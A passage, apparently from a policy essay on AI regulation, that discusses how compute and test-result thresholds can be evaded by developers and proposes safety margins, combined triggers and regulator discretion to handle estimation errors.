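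Companies can also find a way to avoid any trigger. European chemical companies could keep production below one tonne to escape registration, and an AI developer could stop training just short of a computing threshold. A trigger based on test results is worse in this respect unless outsiders run the tests, because a developer can get lighter duties by testing its own model badly.

Raman and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for errors in the estimates. For example, if tests might miss half of a model's successes, a duty meant for models that succeed 20 per cent of the time should begin when the measured rate is 10 per cent. Developers of some harmless models would then have extra work. To limit this, a regulator could combine the triggers, using computing power to decide which developers must run tests and the results to decide which safeguards they need. The regulator should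 also be able to add a model that the formula misses, or exempt one that turns out to be harmless, but it should have to explain why.
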